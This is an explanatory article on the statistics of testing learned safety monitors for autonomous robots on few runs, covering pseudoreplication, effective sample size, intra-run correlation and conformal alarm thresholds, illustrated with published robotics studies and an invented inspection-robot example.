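# Evaluating a learned safety monitor with one test experiment: what the result can and cannot establish

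## Learned safety monitors and how they come to be tested on one run

A learned safety monitor is a model that raises an alarm when it classifies the state of an autonomous system, such as a robot, drone or vehicle, as abnormal or unsafe. It is trained on data from that system and runs alongside the machine's control software, but takes no part in the task. When the alarm sounds, the machine stops or calls a human operator.

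Before anyone relies on such a monitor, they need to know how often it will catch a fault and how often it will raise a false alarm. Experiments on real machines are expensive, so teams often estimate both rates from a single run that they have set aside. A run is one complete experiment, such as a flight or a mission, with its own fresh setup, and it counts as one experiment even if it produces thousands of data points.

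Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, define safety monitors as components that check whether specific safety properties are violated and trigger corrective action. Such monitors don't have to be learned. One of the paper's examples is a factory robot that must not collide with a human. For this, an engineer can write a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser senses. It is harder to write a rule that detects when a vehicle has begun to handle oddly. A learned model helps here because engineers can record the vehicle behaving normally and train the model to recognise departures from the recording.

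The drawback is that abnormality is an imperfect sign of danger. Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar data can be safe, and that data can be dangerous even when they resemble the training data. A monitor trained in dim corridors may well raise an alarm in a sunlit hall where nothing is wrong.

### From sensor record to alarm

*Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of monitors for robot arms. The researchers recorded forces, joint positions and velocities 500 times a second while an arm inserted plugs, drove screws or polished metal. Their software cuts this record into windows, short slices that the monitor scores one at a time. Each window holds 100 readings, or a fifth of a second, and a new window starts at every reading. A 43-second plug insertion therefore yields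 more than 21,000 windows, each nearly identical to its neighbour.

Every window then goes through an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. The team trained the network on normal runs only, so it rebuilds normal motion well and unfamiliar motion badly. The score is the size of the rebuilding error. Other monitors use a different score. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a crane monitor that predicts where the crane will be next and measures how far off the prediction is.

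Whichever score a monitor uses, it raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Grambow and colleagues set the threshold for each sensor channel at the largest error the network made on normal data it had not seen before. They note that adding a margin would reduce false alarms but might make the monitor less sensitive to real failures.

Machines respond to a monitor's alarm in very different ways. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), an alarm from an automated car's monitor triggers an emergency stop. The inspection robot in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) reads gauges in offices and industrial sites. It zooms in when a distant gauge looks blurred, and puts a misread gauge on a list for a second visit. A needless zoom delays the robot by a few minutes, but a needless emergency stop in traffic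 could cause the accident the monitor was meant to prevent. The same error rate can therefore be acceptable on one machine and intolerable on another.

### Missed faults, false alarms and the division of the data

A monitor can fail by missing a fault, which includes raising the alarm too late to help, or by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm). The detection rate is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm in time when a fault occurs, across the conditions the claim covers. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms per run or per hour. Neither rate means much without the other, since a monitor that sounds its alarm constantly would detect every fault.

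Both error rates also depend on what is counted. Beddow and colleagues count whole runs. A normal run passes only if the monitor stays silent throughout, and a faulty run passes only if at least one alarm occurs during the fault. Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026), in *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, had 170 short trials of a four-legged robot but counted individual samples of sensor data. Their model for a missing left front leg flagged 99.89% of the samples from the damaged robot and correctly passed 84.39% of those from the intact one, so roughly one intact sample in six was a false alarm. These false alarms could be concentrated in a few trials or spread across all of them, and the difference would matter to an operator who has to restart the robot each time.

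To measure either rate without bias, a team has to divide its data by purpose. It fits the model to training data, then sets the alarm threshold using a calibration run, which is a normal run not used for training. The calibration run has to be separate because the model has adapted to its training runs and tends to give them unusually low scores. A threshold based on those scores would be too low, and ordinary new runs would cross it. The team uses a test run only to measure performance. If it adjusts the threshold after seeing the result, it has used the run for tuning, and the run can no longer serve as a test.

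Ho and colleagues used separate clips for training, setting thresholds and testing. They trained one model on 14 video clips of successful gauge readings and another on 14 clips of failed ones, and checked the training with six more clips of each kind. They set the thresholds with another 45 successes and 37 failures. The test used 45 successes, 37 failures and 53 clips of conditions, such as glare and blur, that neither model had been trained on. The division is careful, but the data are limited in scope, since the clips last about ten seconds each and all come from two sites within one month.

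### Why test runs are scarce

Limited access to test sites often restricts how many runs a team can make. In 2025 a team from ETH Zurich took two walking robots to LUNA, a hall in Cologne with about 700 square metres of imitation lunar soil. *Toward Lunar Legged Robots* (Fuhrer, Church and colleagues, 2026) reports that the facility controlled entry and let only a few people inside, all in protective equipment and in radio contact with colleagues outside. The team ran only 11 navigation missions, each between 20 and 100 metres long. They prepared the ground by hand, and the packing of the loose soil could vary between trials, so repeating a run exactly was hardly possible.

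Weather can also disrupt tests at sea. *FRONTIERS Final Project Report* (2023), from JERICO-S3, a European programme that gives research teams access to marine observatories, covers the test of a monitor for an underwater glider, a winged robot that moves by changing its buoyancy. Storms delayed the start by several days, and pandemic travel rules kept the London researchers from going to Mallorca. A single glider deployment normally lasts several months, according to *Anomaly detection and fault diagnostics for underwater gliders using deep learning* (Wu, Harris and colleagues, 2022). Some faults are discovered only when a crew recovers the vehicle, and then nobody can tell when they began, so even a run with a real fault may be hard to score.

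Faults are rare and hard to produce on purpose. *Unmonitored Fault Detection in an AUV Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marc Ho, 2019), an honours thesis on a swimming robot with six flippers, describes three attempts to make a flipper fail in the middle of a run. In the first, tape held the flipper so loosely that it flopped about from the start. In the second, a deliberately weak glue repair snapped at the first stroke. The third combined glue and tape and had both problems. None of the attempts recorded the change from healthy to faulty that the monitor was supposed to detect.

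Induced faults can also wreck the machine. Stewart-Height and colleagues observe that simulation avoids damaged robots and waiting for batteries to charge, but they insist that practical use requires physical tests. In *ALFA*, Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) wrote that most fault detection methods of the time had been evaluated only in simulation, and in response they published data from 47 real drone flights. The data cover 66 minutes of normal flight and 13 minutes of flight after a fault, an average of about 17 seconds of post-fault data per flight.

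A study with many test runs can still include only one run of a particular fault. *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) reports 22 test flights, which are now part of that same collection. Seven had an engine failure, two had a stuck elevator, and one had a combined rudder and aileron fault, so the study is a single-run test for that last fault.

None of this applies where a machine resets quickly and a failure breaks nothing. Beddow and colleagues collected 240 runs of their robotic crane, 80 normal and 160 anomalous, with five different operators. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports 40 real-world trials of a robot packing reels, in which the monitor caught 15 of 18 failures and triggered no needless recovery. Studies of field robots seldom have this many runs, but their long sensor records make a small study look large. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV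 Fault Detection* (2026) draws 3,043 windows from 18 drone flights, and only six of those flights had undamaged propellers.

### What field evaluations have used

The glider test off Mallorca comes close to being a test on a single run. The researchers trained their monitor on data from many earlier deployments, though their report does not say how many, and tested it on one glider in one deployment in July 2021. The glider first flew normally at three pitch settings. The crew then removed the right wing, put it back and removed the left one, and after that introduced incorrect ballast and trim. The monitor's scores rose sharply for each missing wing and were fairly high for the other faults. JERICO-S3 concludes that the test validated the method.

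Scores were also high at the very start of the same record, when the glider was behaving normally, because the training data did not include two of the three pitch settings. An operator relying only on the score might have recalled the glider while both wings were still attached. The glider also had a slow leak and a small sensor offset throughout, so the deployment had no entirely healthy period for comparison. The deployment could arguably be counted as several short runs, since the crew took the glider out of the water between faults, but all of them used the same vehicle during one stretch of July, and each fault occurred in only one run.

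Marc Ho's thesis shows how much a monitor's test result can depend on which run a team holds out. He trained his monitor on two normal runs in a swimming pool, then tuned its thresholds on those two and on three pool runs with flippers missing. He had two other normal runs that he had not used for training or tuning. In one, the robot swam in front of a pool water jet, and the monitor never raised an alarm. In the other, in the ocean off Barbados, the monitor flagged 73.8% of the windows although all six flippers were in place. Depending on which of these runs was the only one reported, the monitor would have seemed either free of false alarms or useless.

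Sometimes there is no separate test run. Claridge, Patterson and colleagues, in *Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Detecting Anomalies*, tested a monitor at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on a prototype lunar rover that drove for 30 hours in the Californian desert. Operators noted 18 mobility problems. The team set aside five minutes on either side of each note as test data and trained on everything else, so the training and test data alternate within one campaign. The monitor detected 5 of the 18 events. Its score also spiked when the rover tipped over, but this counted as a miss because the operators wrote their note about 15 minutes later, after a restart, and the scoring rule allowed only three minutes.

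Claridge and colleagues did split the data by whole scenario for a second monitor, trained in simulation, so that no run could appear in both the training and test sets. They had 184 simulated runs to divide, but only one desert campaign.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, with numbers chosen for simplicity. An inspection robot patrols an industrial plant. It makes eight 30-minute runs, each on a different day. Its monitor scores one window per second, or 1,800 windows per run. The monitor is trained on the first four runs, which are normal. The next three, also normal, are calibration runs used to set the alarm threshold.

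The eighth run is the test. The robot operates normally for 25 minutes, or 1,500 windows. Then the team partly engages the brake on one wheel and leaves it dragging for the last five minutes, or 300 windows. The monitor misses the first 30 fault windows, or half a minute, and flags the remaining 270. It also flags three consecutive normal windows earlier in the run.

The team adds the 270 fault windows and 1,497 normal windows that the monitor classified correctly, divides by the total of 1,800, and reports "98% accuracy" in its summary. The arithmetic is right, but all 1,800 windows come from one robot on one day with one dragging brake, and windows from the same run are not independent. Does "98% accuracy" fairly summarize what the team found?

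## Counting the independent experiments behind a claim

The invented team's "98% accuracy" means that the monitor classified 1,767 of 1,800 windows correctly, all from one test run. If the windows were independent, the usual formula would give a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points either way, but that margin doesn't account for differences between runs. On another day, with a wet floor or a more worn brake, the monitor might miss the fault altogether.

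Whether the margin is wrong depends on what the team wants to claim. Each independent unit starts under fresh conditions and counts as one observation for the claim. For a claim about the five minutes with the dragging brake, the unit is the window, and the team hardly needs statistics because the monitor scored all 300 fault windows and flagged 270 of them. If the claim is about next month's patrols, the unit is the run, because each patrol brings a new day, a fresh battery charge and a newly engaged brake, and the team has only one run to support it.

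| Subject of the claim | Independent unit | Units in the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| These five minutes with a dragging brake | Window | 300 |
| New runs of this robot with the same fault | Run | 1 |
| Other robots of the same model | Robot | 1 |
| Other plants | Site | 1 |
| Other kinds of fault | Fault type | 1 |

Ecologists met this problem long before roboticists did. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagines an experimenter who wants to know how fast maple leaves decompose on a lake bottom at a depth of one metre. The experimenter puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot, collects them after a month and averages how much the leaves have decomposed. The average is a fine estimate for that spot but a poor basis for a claim about the whole one-metre depth line, because the rate may vary along it. To measure that variation, the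 experimenter would have to spread the bags along the line. A claim about a whole class of lakes would need bags in several lakes.

All of these designs could use eight bags, but they differ in the number of places. Hurlbert argues that the places are the experimental units and that the bags are better thought of as measuring instruments. A monitor's windows are like the bags. Each window is a measurement of a run, and a team can take as many measurements of one run as its sensors allow.

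### Pseudoreplication

Suppose the experimenter now puts eight bags at one spot on the one-metre line and eight at one spot on the ten-metre line, and a significance test finds a difference. The test shows that the two spots differ, but not that depth has an effect, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. Hurlbert uses the term pseudoreplication for reading such a result as an effect of depth. Pseudoreplication is counting related observations as if they were independent or, more formally, testing for an effect with the wrong error term (the measure of random variation). Here the experimenter used the variation among bags at one spot, but a test for an effect of depth needs the variation among spots.

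A team commits pseudoreplication when it calculates a margin of error from the windows of a single test run and applies that margin to future runs. Reporting a single run is not an error if the team describes it accurately.

The mistake was common in ecology. Hurlbert checked 176 field experiments published from 1960 onwards and found it in 48 of them, nearly half of the 101 that used inferential statistics. In studies of small mammals, he found it in 12 out of 24.

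*Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (Hurlbert, 1993), which looks back on that paper, lists three common forms of the error: simple, temporal and sacrificial. In the simple form, the experimenter takes several samples from a single unit and treats them as several units. In the temporal form, the samples come from the same unit one after another, as a monitor's windows do. The sacrificial form is the most wasteful, because the experimenter has real replicates but pools their samples without tracking which replicate each came from. Treating the 3,043 windows from 18 drone flights in the HEP study as 3,043 separate tests would be an error of this last form.

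Engineers make this mistake too. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a guide for student researchers in electrical engineering and computer science, gives the example of someone who simulates a million data packets crossing a network and reports a sample size of a million. If all the packets came from one run, with one network layout and one random seed, the researcher has "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Confidence intervals based on a sample size of a million can then be more than ten times too narrow.

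The guide recommends finding the level at which the experiment redraws its conditions independently, which might be the random seed, the recorded trace, the machine or the human user. The researcher reduces each unit to one number and does the statistics on those numbers. For a safety monitor, the number could be the share of fault windows flagged in a run, or whether the alarm came in time. The same rule applies outside engineering. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a study of a language model, Nadaf (2026) counts prompts rather than the many answers sampled from each one.

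The reason to reduce 1,800 windows to one number is that a single accident can affect all of them. In one of Hurlbert's examples, a laboratory tests the effect of the pesticide DDT on plankton, with the treated tanks at one end of a bench and the untreated tanks at the other. Someone leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde near the untreated tanks for an afternoon. The experimenter then wrongly concludes that DDT stimulates photosynthesis, and taking more samples from each tank would only make that conclusion look better supported. A loose sensor mount could similarly affect every window in a robot's test run, and there would be no run without the fault for comparison.

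### What the windows of one run are worth

Windows from the same run still hold some information beyond the first one, and a short calculation shows how much. Write the score of window j in run i as

y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

Here μ is the average over all the runs the claim covers, a_i is the amount by which run i as a whole lies above or below that average, and e_ij is the window's own departure from its run. Let σ_b² be the variance of a between runs and σ_w² the variance of e within a run. The total variance σ² is their sum. The intra-run correlation ρ is the share of this total that lies between runs:

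ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

When ρ is close to 1, scores differ between runs but are nearly the same for all windows within a run. When ρ is close to 0, knowing which run a window came from barely helps predict its score.

Now take the average over k runs of m windows each. Averaging shrinks the window departures by a factor of km, because there are km of them. The run departures shrink only by a factor of k, since all m windows of a run share the same a_i. The variance of the average is therefore

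σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)

Substituting ρσ² for σ_b² and (1−ρ)σ² for σ_w² turns this into

(σ²/km) × (1 + (m−1)ρ)

An average of n independent windows would have variance σ²/n. The effective sample size is the n that makes the two equal:

effective sample size = km / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

With ρ = 0 this equals km, so every window counts in full. With ρ = 1 it equals k, the number of runs. For a single run, setting k = 1 and dividing top and bottom by m gives

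1 / (ρ + (1−ρ)/m)

Adding windows shrinks the term (1−ρ)/m but doesn't change ρ, so the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, no matter how long the run lasts or how fast the sensors record.

The 300 fault windows in the invented run have an effective sample size of about 2.0 if ρ = 0.5 and about 1.1 if ρ = 0.9. The table compares these sizes with those from two ways of collecting ten times as much fault data.

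| ρ | One run, 300 windows | One run, 3,000 windows | Ten runs, 300 windows each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75 | 97 | 752 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

Unless ρ is tiny, extending the dragging-brake run from five minutes to 50 adds almost no information, while ten separate runs provide ten times as much as one. Overlapping windows, like those from the robot arm's plug insertion, add even less than the table suggests.

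An effective sample size of 2.0 means that the run gives an estimate of the average score about as precise as two single windows from different runs would give. The figure is easy to misread as two runs. Operators care most about whether the alarm sounds in time when a brake drags, and each run gives only one yes-or-no result on that, however many windows it contains.

### Why one run cannot reveal ρ

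A single test run can't provide an estimate of ρ for the formula, because ρ depends on how much runs differ from each other. The standard estimate of the variance between runs adds up the squared differences between the run averages and their mean, then divides by k−1. With k = 1, both the sum and the divisor are zero, so the estimate is undefined.

Two hypothetical cases could both produce the team's result of 270 flags in 300 windows. In the first, the monitor flags 90% of fault windows in every run, so ρ = 0. In the second, it flags 90% in half of the runs and 10% in the other half, perhaps because it usually misses the fault when the floor is smooth. The run averages then have a variance of 0.16 around an overall rate of 50%, and a yes-or-no flag with that rate has a total variance of 0.25, so ρ = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. In this second case, the 300 windows are equivalent to about 1.6 independent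 ones, and the true rate is 50% even though the team observed 90%.

The team could try to estimate ρ using its three calibration runs, which show roughly how much normal scores vary from day to day, but three runs give a very imprecise estimate of variance. Those runs also contain no dragging brake, and a monitor that is steady on normal data can be erratic on faults. It is sensible to work through several values of ρ, as the table does, and to expect the team to justify low values.

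There is another quantity called the effective sample size, which an analyst can calculate from one run, and it is easy to mistake for the one above. It comes from autocorrelation, the correlation between values in a series that lie a fixed number of steps apart. Scandurra, Alexias and de Villiers (2025), in *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence*, use it to decide when a simulation of fluid flow has gone on long enough for its average to be trustworthy. If r_h is the correlation between values h steps apart in a series of N values, then

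N_eff = N / (1 + 2 × the sum over h, from 1 to N−1, of (1 − h/N) r_h)

Suppose neighbouring normal windows in the test run have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, to 0.81, then 0.73. The 1,500 normal windows then have an N_eff of about 79. Another 25 minutes of patrol would roughly double N_eff.

This figure describes how precisely the team knows the average score of that one patrol. It is calculated from each score's difference from the run's own average, so anything that raised or lowered the whole run cancels out, and the figure can't show how much other patrols would differ from this one. The two quantities can be combined by putting N_eff in place of m in the single-run formula, which allows for neighbouring windows resembling each other even more than the simple model assumes. With ρ = 0.5, using 79 instead of 1,500 lowers the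 result from 1.999 to 1.975, and both values are close to the ceiling of 1/ρ = 2.

The autocorrelation formula also assumes that the series has settled. Scandurra and colleagues first remove the start-up phase and then check that the remaining values have no trend. If a robot's motors warm up during the first ten minutes, its data would need the same treatment before even the narrower figure was meaningful.

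### Robots, sites and objects

Runs are seldom the top level. The runs at one plant share its floors, lighting and layout, just as the windows of one run share a day. If a team visits S sites, makes R runs at each and collects m windows per run, the reasoning used above gives the variance of the overall average as

(site variance)/S + (run variance)/(SR) + (window variance)/(SRm)

The uncertainty from each source of variation shrinks only as the team takes more new samples of that source. More runs at one site reduce the second and third terms but not the first.

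Suppose the variance is 1 between sites, 1 between runs at a site and 8 between windows in a run, with 300 windows per run. An estimate from one run at one site then has a variance of 2.03. Ten runs at that site reduce it to 1.10, but more runs there can never bring it below 1, because for a claim about new sites the team still has a sample of one. One run at each of ten sites reduces it to 0.20. A new site usually costs more than a repeat run, so the best split between sites and runs also depends on the budget.

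The same data can therefore be a large sample for one claim and a tiny one for another. Beddow and colleagues' 240 crane runs provide 240 observations for a claim about that crane with those five operators, but only five for a claim about new operators and one for a claim about other cranes. The gauge-reading robot's test used 135 video clips, but they came from two sites, so a claim about how its monitor would do at a new site rests on a sample of two.

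Several recent robotics papers state what they count as one independent experiment. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, holds that the sample size for a claim about unseen objects is the number of objects, not the number of grasps. By the survey's estimate, testing 20 objects five times each leaves an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way, despite the 100 attempts, and reducing it to 10 points would take about 93 objects. Forty of the surveyed papers report tests on unseen objects, and half of those used ten objects or fewer. For continuous scores, the survey counts runs rather than frames, because frames within a run are correlated.

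*HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026) describes simulated factory work in which a robot does one job after another without a reset. Each job starts from the state the previous one left, so a misplaced part can spoil the next several jobs. The company concludes that analysts must either count each whole run as one observation or model the dependence between jobs. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies programs that learn by trial and error, reports ten independent training runs and labels the average over a run's late stages as a within-run average. *CarryQ* (2026), on encoding robot movements, groups all results from the same demonstration and notes that repeating a measurement does not create a new independent starting state.

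Counting independent experiments correctly can change some findings and leave others intact, so an analyst has to do it to learn which ones hold. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) examines how a change of angle and a time delay combine to affect a robot, using ten tasks with 20 starting states each. The researchers estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random redraws of the data to see how much it varies. They first redrew individual combinations of task and starting state, then whole tasks. The intervals were wider when they redrew whole tasks. All six of the large positive effects remained significant, but one small negative effect did not.

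None of these methods can make up for having very few units. Holiday Robotics warns that the standard corrections for grouped data can be unreliable when there are few runs, and Krishnamachari cautions that bootstrap intervals become too optimistic below about eight units. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) bases some comparisons of models that predict a walking robot's motion on four separate stretches of data. All four would favour the same model by chance one time in eight, so Singh treats no comparison of that size as settled. The paper also reports correcting an earlier version of the analysis that had made every interval narrower by counting each combination of stretch and random seed as a separate observation.

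### When a long run can count as several

A team with one long, varied test run may feel that it should count for more than a repetitive run of the same length. For example, its robot might have spent half an hour crossing three halls, climbing a ramp and finishing in a rainy yard, rather than circling a test bench.

Covering five places makes a run more informative for some claims. If the team wants to describe how the monitor does in different parts of the plant on that day, each part can reasonably serve as a unit. But the five places don't count as five runs in a claim about future days. They share a battery, a sensor calibration and the weather, any of which might make one day differ from the next, so splitting the run leaves the shared departure a_i in every piece.

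To defend the split, the team must first show that whatever varies between runs also varied between the pieces. Stopping the robot, changing the battery, recalibrating the sensors and re-engaging the brake between pieces would help considerably, but driving round a corner would not. Hurlbert does not accept tanks that share one heating or filtration system as independent replicates, because a single motor failure would affect them all. The glider off Mallorca had a similar problem, since its leak and sensor offset lasted through every fault.

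The team should also set the boundaries before it looks at the scores. Otherwise it can draw them to count a long stretch of misses as one failure and a long stretch of detections as six successes.

The pieces must also be long enough. For data that are correlated over time, Krishnamachari recommends redrawing blocks longer than the period over which the correlation persists, then doubling the block length to see whether the confidence interval changes much. This check is useful, but within a single run it can only show that the correlation between nearby scores fades. It would miss a sensor calibration fault that lasts all day. To rule out such a fault, the team has to compare pieces across several runs and show that two pieces from the same run differ about as much as two from different runs. With only one test run, the team has to rely on earlier runs or on an argument from how the robot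 and the site work.

Singh's data show what can happen without such a comparison. They consist of ten 20-second runs of a four-legged robot, which one analysis cut into 300 short, non-overlapping windows. On those windows, one way of training the prediction model beat another at forecasting a single step ahead, with a confidence interval well clear of zero. When the results were counted by run, the advantage appeared in only six of the ten, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.20). The advantage may still be real, since ten runs give a weaker test than 300 independent windows would. But the lack of overlap did not make the windows equivalent to separate runs. For forecasts of 368 steps, the other training method won in all ten runs (p = 0.002), so ten runs were enough to detect a large, consistent effect.

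Valid tests exist for some experiments without replicated treatments, as Hurlbert pointed out in a rebuttal twenty years after the original paper. A team that wants to use such a test has to say which assumption replaces the missing replicates and why it holds for the team's machine.

The lunar rover's desert campaign is a borderline case. If its 18 mobility problems arose separately, it is reasonable to count 18 faults for a claim about more driving by that rover in that desert. For a claim about a different rover or desert, the count is one. The invented inspection robot is a clearer case. Its team engaged the brake only once, so there is only one fault however the data are divided. If the team had released and re-engaged the brake at five places along the route, it could have claimed five faults, but they would all have come from one day's patrol.

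## Setting the alarm threshold from a few normal runs

The inspection robot's team sets its alarm threshold from three calibration runs. Suppose the highest window score was 6.2 in the first run, 7.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third (the whole example is invented). The team sets the threshold at 7.1, so none of the three runs would have set off the alarm. Grambow and colleagues used much the same rule for their robot arm.

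The next patrol may still contain a window that scores 7.3. Conformal prediction derives error rates from the ranks of earlier scores. With three calibration runs, it gives a new normal run about a one in four chance of raising a false alarm.

### From calibration runs to a threshold

The team first finishes training the monitor and makes no further changes to it. It then takes four steps:

1. Score every window of each calibration run and write down the highest score in each.
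2. Sort these n maxima from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the share of normal runs in which a false alarm is acceptable.
4. Compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and set the threshold at the k-th maximum in the sorted list.

With 19 runs and α = 5%, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest maximum. With 39 runs, it is the second largest. With three runs, k is 3.8, which rounds up to 4, but there is no fourth maximum, so three runs are too few to guarantee 5% by this method. The best the team can do is use the largest maximum and accept a rate of 25%.

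The method uses the highest score in each run because a single window above the threshold is enough to stop the robot. If the team instead pooled its 5,400 calibration windows and set the threshold at their 99.9th percentile, about 1.8 of the 1,800 windows in a new patrol would exceed it on average. As with the legged robot's flagged samples, that average doesn't show how many patrols would have a false alarm.

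### The ranking argument

The proof assumes only that the n calibration runs and the new normal run are exchangeable. This means that every ordering of the n + 1 runs was equally likely, so each run had the same chance of being the new one.

If the threshold is the largest calibration maximum, the new run raises a false alarm only if its maximum is higher than all n of the others. At most one of the n + 1 runs can have the outright highest maximum, and because the runs are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have it. These n + 1 equal probabilities add up to at most 1, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/(n + 1), and exactly 1/(n + 1) if ties are impossible.

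The same reasoning works for a lower threshold. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of the n maxima, the new run raises a false alarm only if its own maximum is among the n + 1 − k largest of all n + 1. The probability of that is at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which the formula for k in step 4 keeps at or below α.

The guarantee holds even if windows within a run are strongly correlated, because each run contributes only one number. It also holds for a bad monitor, such as one that gives every window the same score and never detects a fault.

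### The rate for one particular calibration set

The false-alarm rate of 1/(n + 1) is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. If many teams with identical robots each made three calibration runs, their false-alarm rates would average 25%, but each team's rate would depend on its own threshold. A team that recorded an unusually high score would have a high threshold and few false alarms, while a team whose three scores were all low would have a low threshold and many false alarms.

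If the runs are independent, it is easy to calculate how bad an unlucky threshold can be. Pick a rate p, and find the score that a share p of all normal runs would exceed. The threshold falls below that score only if all n calibration maxima do, and each does so with probability 1 − p. The probability that the true false-alarm rate is worse than p is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95th percentile of the true rate:

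p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Calibration runs | Average false-alarm rate per run | 95th percentile of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 35% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 99 | 1% | 3% |

Among teams with three calibration runs, one in 20 would thus have a monitor that raises a false alarm in more than 63% of normal patrols. With 19 runs, the true false alarm rate averages 5% across teams but exceeds 5% for 38% of them, since 0.95¹⁹ is about 0.38. A team that wants to be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than 5% needs 59 calibration runs, about three times as many.

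### How recent robot failure detectors use the method

Several detectors for robot arms set their thresholds this way, usually from a few dozen runs or fewer. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect and tests it on arms that fold towels and wipe up spills. FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), raises an alarm only when the camera images look unfamiliar and the robot's planned movements are also uncertain. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether each camera view changes as predicted from the robot's commands. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tracks the objects on a table and scores how far their movements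 differ from those in human demonstrations.

The last column of the table applies the ranking argument to each study's run counts.

| Study | Calibration runs per threshold | Test runs per task or setting | Lowest average rate those runs can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, real arms | 12 to 23 | 20 or 50 | 7.7% to 4.2% |
| Römer and colleagues, real robots | 10 | 20 | 9.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, simulated and real | 19 | 20 successful, 40 to 120 failed | 5% |
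| Rolland and colleagues, their own two tasks | 50, in two groups | 21 or 51 | 3.8% if the groups are equal |

Simulation allows far more runs. Xu and colleagues used between 70 and 693 simulated runs to set the width of each threshold band, and tested on 125 to 2,000. Römer and colleagues calibrated on 50 simulated runs per task and tested on 300 to 800.

Some of the hardware studies had too few runs for the rates they aimed at. Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% throughout, but in five of the eight hardware configurations they list, fewer than 19 runs set the width. They noticed that on the real robots, changing α within the low range often did not change the threshold, which is a symptom of having too few runs. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over ten target rates from 1% to 10%. With ten calibration runs and a threshold based on run maxima, only the 10% target is achievable.

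FAIL-Detect and Robot-WATCHDOG use a threshold that changes during a run, because normal scores rise and fall as a task proceeds. Both average the scores of one group of normal runs to get an expected curve. They then find the largest deviation from that curve for each run in a second group, and rank these deviations as they would rank maximum scores. The ranking argument still holds, but only the runs in the second group count towards n.

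Rolland and colleagues call their level approximate because they skipped the small correction that the "+ 1" in step 4 provides. If 25 runs set the width, the plain 95% rule picks the 24th smallest deviation, which guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 2/26, or 7.7%. The corrected rule picks the largest deviation and guarantees at most 3.8%. The researchers acknowledge that the difference matters at their sample sizes. They also report that the observed rates did not match the nominal ones, with a setting of 5% flagging between 0.2% and 3% of normal time steps. But α applies to whole runs, and if the flagged steps were spread thinly, flagging 1% of steps could mean a false alarm in nearly every run. Their main detection results average over settings of α from 80% to 95%, which would allow a false alarm in most normal runs.

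When a monitor uses more than one score, its false alarm rate depends on how the scores are combined. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores cross their thresholds, so it can't raise more false alarms than either score would alone, and the guarantee still holds. Huang and colleagues set a 5% threshold for each of two cameras. An operator who stopped the robot whenever either camera's monitor raised an alarm could get false alarms in up to 10% of normal runs.

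Römer and colleagues trained the part of FIPER that recognises unfamiliar images on the same runs they used for calibration, which tends to make the threshold too low. They state that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs, but that sharing them worked well in their experiments.

A threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms can miss many more failures than one without. Averaged over FIPER's five tasks, thresholds based on run maxima, which have the guarantee, caught 59% of failures and falsely flagged 13% of successful runs. A threshold that treated each moment of the run separately, which has no guarantee, caught 91% of failures but falsely flagged 35% of successful runs. It also scored best on the researchers' own measure, which rewards early warnings. Neither false-alarm figure is a clean check of the guarantee, because many test runs took place under deliberately changed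 conditions.

Huang and colleagues followed the textbook procedure most closely. For each of four tasks, they set the threshold at the highest score the monitor gave in any of 19 normal runs. They then tested the monitor on 80 new successful runs and 320 failed ones across the four tasks. With the camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor caught 95.6% of the failures and raised a false alarm in two of the 80 successful runs. Both false alarms occurred in the task of placing a ring over a post, so the false alarm rate was 10% in that task and zero in the other three. With a fixed camera, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 46.2% of the failures.

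### A guarantee for missed faults

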